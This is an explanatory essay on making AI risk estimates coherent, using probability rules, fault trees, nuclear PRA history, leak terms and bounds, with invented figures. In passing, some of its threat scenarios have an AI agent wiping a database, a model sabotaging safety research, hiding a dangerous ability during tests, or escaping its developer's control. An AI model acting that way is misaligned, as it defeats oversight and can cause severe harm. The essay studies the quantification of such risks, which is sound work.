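# Checking AI risk estimates against each other: sums, shared causes and base rates

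## What a scenario estimate says and what coherence requires

AI risk assessment means estimating how likely an AI system is to contribute to serious harm and how serious that harm would be. Developers usually assess one threat scenario at a time. A threat scenario is a course of events that ends in harm, such as a user making a pathogen with a model's help, criminals using a model to attack a power grid, or a model sabotaging the research meant to keep it safe. Different teams study different scenarios because the scenarios require different expertise, such as virology or network engineering, and each team reports separately.

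The biology team, the security team and three others each rate their own risk "low", but nobody states what the five ratings imply together. Anthropic is among the developers that publish verbal ratings of this kind. If "low" covers anything under 2% a year, the yearly chance that at least one of the five harms occurs could be a small fraction of 1% or close to 10%, and a reader can't tell which from the ratings. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes qualitative assessment, which generally produces adjectives such as "small", from quantitative analysis, which produces probabilities and consequences. Readers can't add up adjectives, but once the teams supply numbers, anyone can check whether the estimates are coherent, meaning that together they agree with the rules of probability.

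### Three questions

The definition of risk that most engineers use comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

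R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives a shorter definition that is also common, the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. This makes risk an expected value with a unit such as euros per year, and summing it over scenarios gives the expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick think the multiplication loses too much information. A 1% chance of a thousand deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but few people would regard them as the same danger. Kaplan and Garrick instead sort the scenarios by severity and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The result is a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Expected harm is still useful for comparing costs with benefits, but the curve is safer to use for AI scenarios, where most of the worry concerns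 rare and very large harms.

Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for something one could count over repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They define the scale with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that a blind draw will give you number 632 or lower. The same scale works for a horse race, or for something that will happen only once. We can't repeat next year many times and count the pathogen attacks, so a scenario estimate for AI is nearly always a degree of confidence, even when it draws on frequencies from related events.

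### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts seldom guess the probability of a whole scenario in one go. They break it into steps, and two kinds of diagram help.

An event tree starts with some initial failure and works forward. Suppose a company gives an AI coding agent access to its live database, and puts the chance that the agent issues a command to wipe the database at 10% a year. A permission check blocks 80% of such commands and lets 20% through. If the command goes through, staff manage to restore the data from backup 95% of the time. The tree then has three ends:

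- the check blocks the command: 10% × 80% = 8%
- the data vanish and staff restore them: 10% × 20% × 95% = 1.9%
- the data are gone for good: 10% × 20% × 5% = 0.1%

The probabilities at the ends of the tree add up to the 10% it started with, because each branching only divides the probability that reaches it. Adding them up from the worst outcome gives the company a 0.1% chance of permanent loss and a 2% chance of an outage or worse. These cumulative figures form a very small version of Kaplan and Garrick's curve.

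A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a failure back to its possible causes. Suppose restoring the data, which has a 5% chance of failing, fails if the restore procedure breaks down or if both of the company's two backup copies are unusable. An OR gate joins these two causes, so one can add their probabilities when they are small. The second cause requires both copies to be unusable, which makes it an AND gate, and one multiplies the probabilities for the two copies if they are independent. If each copy has a 10% chance of being unusable, the chance that both are is 1%. Adding 4% for the procedure gives 5%, or 4.96% after subtracting the small overlap.

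The weak point is the assumption that the two copies fail independently. The agent's credentials might let it wipe both with the same command. In the extreme case, the second copy fails whenever the first does, so the AND gate gives 10% instead of 1%, and the chance of failing to restore rises to about 14%. The chance of permanent loss rises from 0.1% to nearly 0.3% a year, even though the figures for single components haven't changed.

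The first large use of these methods was on nuclear power stations. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. According to the historian Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate and combine the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. The result was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually cited as WASH-1400. Commercial reactors of the relevant kind had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk by counting past meltdowns. Instead, it drew event trees that led to about a thousand core-melt sequences and used fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems in those sequences would fail. It took the failure rates of pumps, valves and similar parts largely from wider industrial experience.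 It then sorted the sequences by the size of the radioactive release and added up the probabilities within each category, where a few sequences usually determined the total. The categories with a melted core add up to about 6 in 100,000 a year for one of the two reactor types and about 3 in 100,000 for the other. The team published an overall figure of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

This began probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the practice of listing accident sequences, estimating each and combining them into a figure for the whole system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the study the first full-scope use of PRA techniques. Kaplan and Garrick report that an official review committee's main criticism concerned how uncertain the risk curves were. In its own account of the period, the Commission grants that fault trees were good at finding unexpected weaknesses, but considers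 the meltdown odds realistic only if there were enough data and the engineers were imaginative enough to think of the important sequences. Rasmussen's team warned of serious errors from assuming that all failures are independent, and put a substantial part of its effort into looking for single events that would disable several systems at once. How the estimate compares with the later record of reactor accidents is a question about base rates.

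### The rules and the argument for them

Four rules are enough for everything that follows. P(A) stands for the probability of A.

1. **Range.** Every probability lies between 0 and 1, and something certain to happen has probability 1.
2. **Addition.** If A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
3. **Conditional probability.** The probability of A given that B has happened is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Turned round, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), which is the multiplication along the branches of an event tree.
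4. **Total probability.** If exactly one of B₁, …, Bₙ must be the case, then P(A) = P(A | B₁)P(B₁) + … + P(A | Bₙ)P(Bₙ).

The first two requirements imply that a special case cannot be more probable than the general one. For example, the estimate for "pathogen attack by a state-funded group" must be no higher than the estimate for "pathogen attack".

Many checks in practice use the fourth. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the filter screening an AI purchasing agent's email is faulty. A fraudster has a 20% chance of tricking the agent into a large payment during the year if the filter is faulty, and a 1% chance if it works. The total probability of the fraud is 5% × 20% + 95% × 1% = 1.95%. If a colleague's report puts the same fraud at 0.8%, the two reports conflict. The first term of the sum is enough to show this, because the faulty filter alone contributes 1%, which is already more than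 0.8%.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended these rules by treating probabilities as betting prices. If you think an event has a 2% chance, then $2 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and you should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. Suppose an analyst gives a 1% chance that an insider will commit this year's first theft of a model's weights, a 2% chance that an outsider will, and a 2% chance that there will be any theft at all. At those prices, the analyst will buy the first two tickets for $3 in total and sell the third for $2, which leaves the analyst down $1. If there is no theft, no ticket pays. If there is a theft, the analyst collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on the ticket sold, so the analyst loses $1 in either case.

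For any betting prices that break the rules of probability, some set of bets guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains this rule by rule. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that, with some restrictions on the bets, prices that obey the rules are safe from a guaranteed loss. De Finetti called prices that are safe in this way "coherent".

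This argument faces objections, some of them good. One is that the analyst can refuse to bet. Another is that an opponent could take the other side of every ticket and hand the analyst a guaranteed profit. If a possible sure loss counts against incoherence, a possible sure gain seems to count in its favour. The philosopher Alan Hájek raises this second objection and proposes reformulating the argument to answer it, so that the analyst accepts favourable bets as well as fair ones.

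We can probably leave money out when judging risk estimates. Both de Finetti and Frank Ramsey, who had the idea earlier, regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. The two tickets the analyst bought pay the same as the third in every case, so the analyst priced the same payoff at both $3 and $2. This inconsistency is a defect in the estimates whether or not anyone bets on them.

The argument applies to a single bettor. Two teams can disagree about the probability of a cyberattack without either being incoherent. But a developer that publishes both teams' figures in one assessment, as its own view, is in the same position as the analyst with the three tickets.

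### Coherent and badly wrong

Kaplan and Garrick tell of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If someone had asked him whether it was risky to reach in for his mail, he would have said of course not. Expressed as probabilities, his view would be near 0 for a snake and near 1 for no snake, which is coherent as long as the two sum to 1. Kaplan and Garrick use the story to argue that risk is relative to what the observer knows. It also shows that estimates can satisfy the rules of probability while giving almost no chance to something that is true.

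The same thing can happen with figures that look more reasonable. Suppose a company runs 100 of the coding agents described above, each with its own database, and gives each a 0.1% chance of causing a permanent loss in a year and a 99.9% chance of not doing so. It therefore expects one loss every ten years across all the agents, but eight occur in the first year. The estimates were coherent, but the 0.1% figure was too low by a factor of roughly 80.

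Incoherence does not measure how far off a set of estimates is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes a statement and its negation each to degree 0.51, and so would pay $1.02 for a pair of bets certain to return $1. If the statement is that a fair coin will land heads, these incoherent estimates are each off by one percentage point, while the coherent estimates of 0.99 for heads and 0.01 for tails are each off by 49. When a set of estimates fails a coherence test, at least one of them has to change, but it takes outside evidence to determine which.

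### Matching the units

A good many apparent contradictions disappear once one looks at what the numbers measure. These five all come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study:

| Probability per year | What could happen | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | A core melts | 100 reactors |
| 1 in 20,000 | A core melts | One reactor |
| 1 in 30,000 | An accident kills ten or more people soon afterwards | 100 reactors |
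| 1 in 3,000,000 | An accident kills ten or more people soon afterwards | One reactor |
| 1 in 5,000,000,000 | An accident kills a given person who lives near a reactor | 100 reactors |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 25 million, but they are consistent. Going from one reactor to a hundred multiplies the probability by a hundred. Going from a melted core to ten deaths divides it by about 170, because the team expected most melts to kill few people or none. Someone who saw 1 in 3,000,000 in one report and 1 in 200 in another might well conclude, wrongly, that one of the reports was badly mistaken.

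AI risk estimates need the same care over period and severity. One team may estimate risk over a calendar year and another over the time a model stays on sale. The threshold for a "major cyberattack" might be $100 million of damage or $1 billion. The estimates must also be for the same model with the same safeguards. Kaplan and Garrick compare crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it on the Queen Elizabeth. The hazard is the same in both, but the protection is very different. Similarly, the risk from a model with misuse filters differs from the risk from the same model after a thief has removed them.

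Probability and frequency differ noticeably when events are common. An event that happens on average once every two years has a frequency of 0.5 a year, but if occurrences are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is only 39%. At 1% a year the difference is negligible. A single probability also doesn't show how uncertain the frequency is. A team that thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year will report 1%, and so will a team that is sure of 1%. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk replaces each single probability with a distribution over frequencies.

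When an estimate is a spread of values, it also matters which point a team reports. In the reactor study, the figures for single sequences do not always add up to the totals printed beneath them, partly because the totals are medians, which, unlike means, generally can't be added. For the lopsided (lognormal) distribution that Rasmussen's team used for failure rates, the mean is about 2.7 times the median if the 95th percentile is ten times the median. A list of medians can therefore make the same risks look a good deal safer than a list of means would.

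Estimates also differ in whether they cover the total risk from any cause or only the uplift, the part due to AI. The difference matters for cyberattacks, which happened before there were capable AI models. Suppose one team estimates that AI adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack in one year, and another estimates a 6% chance of such an attack from any cause over three years. If both teams believe that the yearly risk without AI is 1.5%, the yearly total is 2%. Treating the years as independent, the three-year total is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, so the two estimates agree after rounding.

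### Five invented estimates

A fixed example helps show how the checks work on a whole set of estimates. The developer and the figures here are invented, so they are not evidence of how large the real risks are.

| Scenario | Probability in one year |
|---|---|
| A. Pathogen attack | 0.2% |
| B. Major cyberattack | 1.0% |
| C. Sabotage of safety research by a model | 0.5% |
| D. A model running outside its developer's control | 0.3% |
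| E. Harm after theft of model weights | 0.8% |

We assume the developer has already put the estimates in the same units. Each figure is the mean probability of at least one such event in the same calendar year, with the same models and current safeguards. All five teams use the same cut-off for severe harm and count only events to which the developer's models contribute.

Every figure lies between 0 and 1, so the set satisfies the first rule. The second rule is harder to apply because it covers only events that cannot happen together. If someone steals the model's weights and uses them for a major cyberattack, the attack fits the descriptions of both B and E, and the table has no rule for choosing between them.

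## Whether the scenarios overlap or leave gaps

A simple sum of the five estimates would count a cyberattack with stolen weights twice and leave out any harm that none of the five teams studies. Double counting makes the total too high and omissions make it too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The developer therefore has to check the list of scenarios for overlaps and gaps before adding any numbers.

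### Sorting events so that each counts once

Kaplan and Garrick ask analysts to choose mutually exclusive categories, so that no event falls into more than one. The outcomes of an event tree meet this condition automatically. In the database example, every wipe command leads to exactly one of the three outcomes, so the addition rule applies to them directly.

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) uses a pair of diagrams to show that separate trees can lead to the same end state without double counting. A fire in the server room can also destroy the database, and the company should add the probability of such a fire to the probability of a loss through the agent. Double counting occurs when the same course of events is in both trees. If one tree started with "the agent wipes the database" and the other with "the backups fail", a single loss involving both events could be counted twice.

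Lists of AI threats seldom form a tree with separate branches, because people name some scenarios after the attacker, some after the method and some after the target. If a state-funded group uses automated phishing to attack a hospital, the attack belongs under "attack by a state-funded group", "automated phishing" and "attack on a hospital". The invented list has the same fault, because B describes a kind of harm and E describes how someone got hold of the model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, also find many overlapping entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large published catalogue of risks from AI.

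One remedy is to sort by actor, target and method together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk-modelling organisation SaferAI, defines each scenario as one actor, one target and one type of attack, such as a criminal gang that holds a hospital's files to ransom. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations. These overlap if the categories for actors, targets or methods overlap, which sometimes happens because a gang may work for a state, and the same malware may hit banks and hospitals. A developer would need a rule for these cases, such as filing each attack under the target that lost the most.

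Double counting can also occur inside a scenario, where it lowers the risk estimate instead of raising it. Suppose security staff catch half of all intruders, and a modeller allows for this both in the step "enter the network" and in the step "move through the network". Multiplying 50% by 50% gives the intruder a 25% chance of escaping notice, when the right figure is 50%. For this reason, Murray and colleagues avoid steps that can fail in the same way as an earlier step.

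### Correcting the five estimates

The five estimates add up to 2.8%. To find the overlap, the developer asks the weight-theft team what the thieves do in the cases behind its 0.8%. The team answers that 0.3 percentage points come from major cyberattacks and 0.5 from other harms, such as mass fraud. The cyber team confirms that its 1.0% includes attacks with stolen copies of the model. Both figures therefore include the 0.3 points, so the developer redefines E as harm that follows the theft of model weights, excluding major cyberattacks. This lowers E to 0.5% and the sum to 2.5%.

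In symbols, P(B or E) = P(B) + P(E and not B). The same approach works for a list of any length if each event counts only in the first row it fits.

The developer needs the cyber team's answer because, if that team had considered only attackers who use the model through the developer's own service, only E would have covered attacks with stolen weights, and removing them from E would have created a gap. The developer could also have left E at 0.8% and cut B to 0.7%, with the same sum. Either way, it should record that the 0.3 points depend on weight theft, because perfect protection of the weights would remove up to 0.8 points from the total, although E's corrected estimate is only 0.5%.

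This correction applies to a single event that fits two descriptions. A pathogen attack in March and an unrelated cyberattack in October are separate events, so both belong on the list. Their effect on the total depends on how the estimates are added.

### When one scenario causes another

Suppose a sixth team reports a 3% chance that a model hides a dangerous ability during safety tests. Adding this figure would more than double the total, to 5.5%. But hiding an ability causes harm only if the developer then releases the model and the ability leads to a cyberattack, a pathogen attack or an escape from the developer's control, all of which already have rows.

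Kaplan draws such cases as one tree leading into a "mid state" and another leading out of it. Only the probabilities of end states should be added together. In the reactor study, a core melt is a mid state, so its 1 in 20,000 chance should not be added to the 1 in 3,000,000 chance of ten or more early deaths, which result from the melt.

The developer can still use the sixth team's 3% by multiplying it by the chance that hiding an ability leads to severe harm within the year. If that chance is 10%, hidden abilities account for 3% × 10% = 0.3 percentage points of risk. The developer then asks the other teams whether they allowed for hidden abilities. If they did, their estimates already include the 0.3 points and the total stays at 2.5%. If they assumed the test results were accurate, their estimates are too low, and the developer should add the 0.3 points to the rows for the resulting harms.

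Sabotage of safety research (row C) is harder to place because it does most of its damage by letting unsafe models through, and one of those models might escape control (row D). The example assumes that the teams defined C and D so that each harmful event belongs to only one row. Sabotage may still make a later escape more likely, but that requires a conditional probability, not a change to the list.

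### Scenarios that nobody listed

A developer's list of scenarios contains only what somebody wrote down, however well the developer sorts it. Kaplan and Garrick describe a critic of the *Reactor Safety Study* who argued that any analysis is finite while the real list of scenarios is infinite, and who worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. They accept the point but deny that it rules out building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. That is a fair reply when someone is choosing between two options. It helps less when a developer compares one total with a fixed limit, because there is no second incomplete analysis to compare with the first.

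Nuclear engineers call this problem completeness uncertainty. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, calls the results of such assessments generally inaccurate and gives missing contributors as a primary reason. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguish gaps that analysts know about from gaps they don't. Analysts may knowingly leave something out because no agreed method exists, as with the effects of ageing equipment or poor organisation, or because a full model would cost too much. They can often put an upper limit on the risk from such a gap by assuming the worst credible outcome and the highest credible frequency. They can't do this for gaps they don't know about, so the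 Commission relies on other protection, such as safety margins.

Analysts also screen out items they consider too small to matter. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a PRA standard with criteria for screening hazards, component failures, human errors and accident sequences. Analysts can screen out some hazards without numbers, and Drouin and colleagues give the example of an avalanche in the middle of a desert. They also let analysts drop a hazard that is already evaluated as part of another, which prevents double counting.

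They set two limits on dropping sequences that could happen but seem minor. Each dropped sequence should contribute less than 1% of the core-damage frequency from its hazard, such as fire or flooding, and all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%. Under the 1% limit alone, an analyst could drop sixty sequences worth 0.9% each and leave out 54% of the risk, or split one important sequence into dozens of variants and drop them all. The 5% limit prevents both. If the dropped sequences together exceed it, the analyst has to lower the limit for single sequences.

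A fine grid of AI scenarios is open to the same error. Suppose a team models ten of the 560 combinations of actor, target and method and drops the other 550, each of which has a 0.002% chance of causing severe harm in a year. Each of these probabilities is less than a thousandth of the 2.5% total, but together they come to 1.1%, more than the entire estimate for B. The team could let each modelled scenario represent its neighbours, but then its probability has to include theirs. Any set of "representative" scenarios is worth checking for this error, including the nine cyber models SaferAI built and the pathways Anthropic describes as representative.

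A single scenario can also have gaps. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert judging whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such attempts succeed, by whatever route. If a modeller splits the question into specific routes, the list will inevitably miss some real ones. The researchers therefore advise against splitting a step when the choice of parts would introduce more error than a single overall judgment. People tend to overlook branches missing from a tree diagram, so a detailed one can look more complete than it is.

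Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk models and concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is good enough for finding the main pathways or comparing safeguards, but it is much weaker support for a claim that a system is safe. The researchers know of no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even for cyberattacks, and there are no historical cases of loss of control to draw on.

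### The leak term

Kaplan and Garrick answer their critic by adding a row to the list, an "other" category for every scenario that is not on it. The probability in that row is a leak term. The name belongs to a formula called noisy-OR, a relative of the OR gate in a fault tree. With an ordinary OR gate, each listed cause is certain to produce the failure and nothing else can. With a noisy-OR gate, a cause produces the failure only with some probability, and the leak term allows for a failure without any of the listed causes. Applied to a list of scenarios, the formula is:

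P(harm) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that scenario i causes severe harm during the year, and λ is the leak term. The product is the chance that the year passes without severe harm, listed or unlisted. For the five corrected estimates, the formula gives 2.48% with no leak and 2.96% with a leak of 0.5%. Both are slightly below the plain sums of 2.5% and 3.0% because the formula treats the scenarios as independent and allows for two of them in the same year. To calculate expected harm, the developer would also have to estimate the likely severity of unlisted harms, which is at least as hard as estimating their probability.

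There is always some evidence about how likely the unlisted scenarios are. Kaplan and Garrick note that these scenarios have not happened yet, since otherwise they would be on the list. For a new technology, this is weak evidence. If the probability of an unlisted catastrophe is 0.5% a year, the chance of three years without one is 98.5%. At 5% a year the chance is still 86%, so three years without a catastrophe barely help to distinguish the two rates.

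Comparing two independent lists gives an estimate of how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose one group lists 20 scenarios, a second group lists 15 without seeing the first list, and 12 are on both. The second group found 60% of the first group's scenarios. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, there are 25 in total, and since the two lists together contain 23, about two are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method will underestimate the gap if both groups have read the same papers and so miss the same things. It also estimates only the number of missing scenarios, so someone still has to judge how probable they are.

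Past surprises come closer to giving a probability for unlisted scenarios. A developer could look back at a dozen serious incidents and check whether the risk assessments of the time had listed anything like them. If the assessments had missed three of the twelve, and the same share held for catastrophes, the listed 2.5% would be three quarters of the total and unlisted scenarios would add about 0.8%. A dozen incidents is a small sample, though, and catastrophes may not resemble ordinary incidents.

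### Writing and pricing new scenarios

A developer can also keep looking for new scenarios and record how quickly they turn up. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular procedure for this. It divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. In each round, one body writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimates how probable the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The first body then publishes the story with a revised estimate of the overall risk.

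Carpenter and colleagues follow an existing exercise in terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, although nothing of the kind had ever happened. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch a terrorist who uses an AI model to find a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. Underwriters can price the damage more easily when they know how many people are on the trains. The detail also shows where someone could intervene, for example by monitoring laboratories.

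Carpenter and colleagues separate writers from underwriters to keep frightening stories from inflating the probabilities. They also calculate how much expected harm an analyst misses by never speculating. If the analyst has probability π of noticing an imagined risk, the estimate falls short on average by (1 − π) × yearly frequency × average damage. A risk with a yearly frequency of 0.4% and average damage of $10 billion has an expected harm of $40 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of noticing it would leave out $30 million of that on average. Their stopping rule allows another round as long as the better estimates and the ideas for prevention are worth more than the cost of writing and pricing the story. They accept that the rounds might go on forever if new kinds of risk keep appearing.

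The procedure moves scenarios from the leak term onto the list, but it does not estimate the risk that remains unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues treat that risk as an input to their model. A developer could make a rough estimate from the record of past rounds. If three rounds of equal effort added 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 points to the total, and each further round added half as much as the one before, all future rounds together would add another 0.1 points. This estimate covers only scenarios that the same writers would eventually think of. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writers have blind spots and favour risks they already understand, and that speculating at all may make an analyst overconfident about the remaining risk. They also point out that a misaligned AI system, unlike a reactor, might choose a harmful action because humans had not imagined it. The procedure is so far a proposal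 with a mathematical model, and they think the best test would be to try it.

### Is a guess better than zero?

One objection to a leak term is that it is a guess. A developer can choose a small leak to keep its total under a limit, and a critic can choose a large one to push the total over it. Nobody can design a safeguard against "other" scenarios, and no team is responsible for them. Readers who see the row in the list may also assume that someone has dealt with the problem of missing scenarios.

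The usual reply is that leaving the leak out sets it to zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly a wrong one. I think this is right when a developer presents the total as its whole risk, but too strong when the developer clearly labels the total as covering only the listed scenarios, because the developer then makes no claim about the rest. But a developer can't reasonably conclude that its whole risk is below a limit just because the sum of the listed scenarios is.

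An analyst can often avoid guessing the size of the leak by working backwards from the decision. If the limit is 3% a year and the listed scenarios come to 2.5%, the developer is within the limit only if the leak is below about 0.5%. The figure of 0.8% from past surprises would then put the developer over the limit, but it would make no difference if the limit were 10%. Drouin and colleagues apply the same logic to items that an analyst has not modelled, so the closer the result is to the limit, the more convincing the argument has to be that the missing items don't matter.

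No such evidence exists for the invented developer, so the calculations below add no leak term to its five estimates. Any total is therefore a lower bound, even if all five estimates are right.

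## Adding scenario estimates and dividing a risk limit among them

Once each event counts in only one row, the invented developer can start adding. A pathogen attack and a major cyberattack could still fall in the same year, though. The sum of the two estimates counts such a year twice, so the developer has to subtract it once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the attacks are independent, the chance of both in one year is 0.2% × 1.0% = 0.002%, so the chance of at least one is 1.198% instead of the sum, 1.2%.

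With three scenarios, a year in which all of them occur appears three times in the sum. Subtracting the three pairs removes that year three times, so it has to go back in once:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

This method is called inclusion-exclusion, and it extends to longer lists by subtracting the probabilities of pairs, adding those of triples, and so on. The five corrected estimates (0.2%, 1.0%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.5%) sum to 2.5%. If the scenarios are independent, the probabilities of the ten pairs sum to 0.0231% and those of the ten triples to 0.0001%. Subtracting the pairs and adding the triples gives 2.48%, which matches the result of the noisy-OR formula with no leak.

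The method is exact, but it needs 31 terms for five scenarios and more than a million for twenty. Unless the scenarios are independent, every combination also needs its own estimate, and hardly anyone has tried to estimate the chance that three particular catastrophes happen in the same year.

### Two shortcuts and where they fail

Nuclear plant analysts have the same problem on a larger scale. They work with minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to cause the accident. In the database example, "the restore procedure breaks down" is one minimal cut set and "both backup copies are unusable" is another. A full plant model can contain thousands of cut sets.

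The simplest shortcut is the rare-event approximation, which adds the probabilities and ignores every overlap. A closer one is the minimal cut set upper bound, which combines the cut sets as if they were independent, using the noisy-OR formula with no leak. The software company PTC compares the two in its manual page *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods*, using three cut sets with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 6%. The plain sum is 21%, the upper bound is 19.63% and the exact answer is 18.55%. Stopping inclusion-exclusion after subtracting the pairwise overlaps gives 18.4%, which is slightly too low because the triple overlap hasn't been added back.

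The plain sum becomes useless when probabilities are large. If a strong earthquake gives each of three accident sequences a 50% chance, their sum is 150%. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) describes this as a known difficulty in earthquake models. The same problem arises over long periods. A yearly risk of 2.5% adds up to 125% over 50 years, while the chance of at least one harm is about 72% if the years are independent.

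The upper bound is reliable for most fault trees, where cut sets often share a component and so tend to occur together. It is too low when one scenario makes another less likely. Suppose the developer would shut down its service after any severe incident, so that no second one could follow that year. The true total would then be 2.5%, slightly above the formula's 2.48%. The error matters when probabilities are large. If two outcomes exclude each other and have chances of 40% and 50%, their total is 90%, but the formula gives 70%.

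### Bounds that need no assumption about dependence

The total cannot be lower than the largest estimate, because every year with a major cyberattack is a year with at least one of the five harms. Nor can it be higher than the sum, which counts every such year at least once. For any list of scenarios:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The invented developer's total therefore lies between 1.0% and 2.5%. It is 1.0% if the other four harms occur only in years with a major cyberattack, and 2.5% if no two harms occur in the same year.

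The sum is also exactly the expected number of the five scenarios that occur in a year, here 0.025, or one every 40 years on average. Dependence between the scenarios doesn't change this number, but it does affect how often several occur in the same year. There could be one scenario in each of 2.5% of years, or an average of two and a half in each of 1.0% of years.

These bounds provide a quick test of any overall figure. If the developer's chief executive puts the total risk at 0.8%, that contradicts the cyber team's 1.0%. A figure of 4% is coherent only if at least 1.5 points come from scenarios that are not on the list. Any figure from 1.0% to 2.5% is consistent with the scenario estimates, and narrowing that range requires a model of how the scenarios depend on one another. If they are independent, the total is almost at the top of the range. Shared causes can therefore lower the chance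 of at least one harm considerably, but only by making years with several harms more likely.

### Why expected harm is easier to add

Expected harms can be added without this correction. Suppose a major cyberattack has a 1.0% chance of happening each year, harm after weight theft has a 0.5% chance, and each would cost $2 billion. Their expected costs are $20 million and $10 million a year, or $30 million together.

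The expected annual cost is the same whether or not the cyberattack and the weight-theft harm happen in the same year. If they never do, the developer faces a 1.5% chance of losing $2 billion, an expected cost of $30 million. If the weight-theft harm happens only in years with a cyberattack, the developer faces a 0.5% chance of losing $4 billion and a 0.5% chance of losing $2 billion. These contribute $20 million and $10 million, so the expected cost is again $30 million.

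The chance of losing $4 billion has risen from zero to 0.5%, though, and the expected cost does not reflect this. This is another reason to keep Kaplan and Garrick's curve alongside the average. Adding expected costs also assumes that two attacks together cost the sum of what each would cost alone. If two attacks in one year overwhelmed the same repair crews and cost $6 billion together, the expected cost in the second case would be $40 million.

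### Adding estimates that are themselves uncertain

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all five teams report a mean of 0.5%. Each gives an 80% chance that its scenario's true yearly risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 2.1%, so the median is 0.1% and the 95th percentile is 2.1%. The table compares the sum of the teams' figures with the correct figure for the total, ignoring the small overlaps between scenarios.

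| Figure | Sum of the five | Total if the teams' errors are unrelated | Total if all five are wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Median | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 95th percentile | 10.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% |

When the errors are unrelated, all five risks are low only 33% of the time, so the median total includes one high risk. All five are high in only about one case in 3,000, so the total's 95th percentile is well below 10.5%. The last column applies if, for example, every team relied on the same guess about how capable the model is. Medians and percentiles then add up correctly, but the developer could rely on this only if it knew that the errors coincided so completely.

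Only the means add in both cases. The IAEA states that mean frequencies add however wide the uncertainty and however the inputs depend on one another. It also notes that the total can be less uncertain, relative to its size, than its parts. In the example with unrelated errors, the 95th percentile is 4.2 times the mean for each scenario and 2.6 times for the total.

Adding 95th percentiles can understate how high the total risk might be. If the high value had a 4% chance instead of 20%, each team's 95th percentile would be 0.1%, and the five would add up to 0.5%, but there would be an 18% chance that at least one risk was high and the total was 2.5% or more.

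### Mixing cautious figures with best estimates

Teams with little data often report a cautious upper figure instead of a mean. Suppose the loss-of-control team reports an upper figure of 3.0% for row D instead of a mean of 0.3%. The developer's total rises from 2.5% to 5.2%, and row D now accounts for 58% of it.

This distorts the other rows as well. Weight theft is involved in 30% of the cyber risk and in all of row E. The IAEA gives a formula for combining such shares, which weights each by its row's part of the total. With the original estimates:

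30% × (1.0 / 2.5) + 100% × (0.5 / 2.5) = 32%

With the inflated D, the same calculation gives 15%. Protecting the weights would prevent just as much harm as before, but it now looks half as important, so too much caution about D could lead to too little about the weights. The IAEA similarly warns that a very cautious earthquake model in a reactor study can hide what matters among the other hazards.

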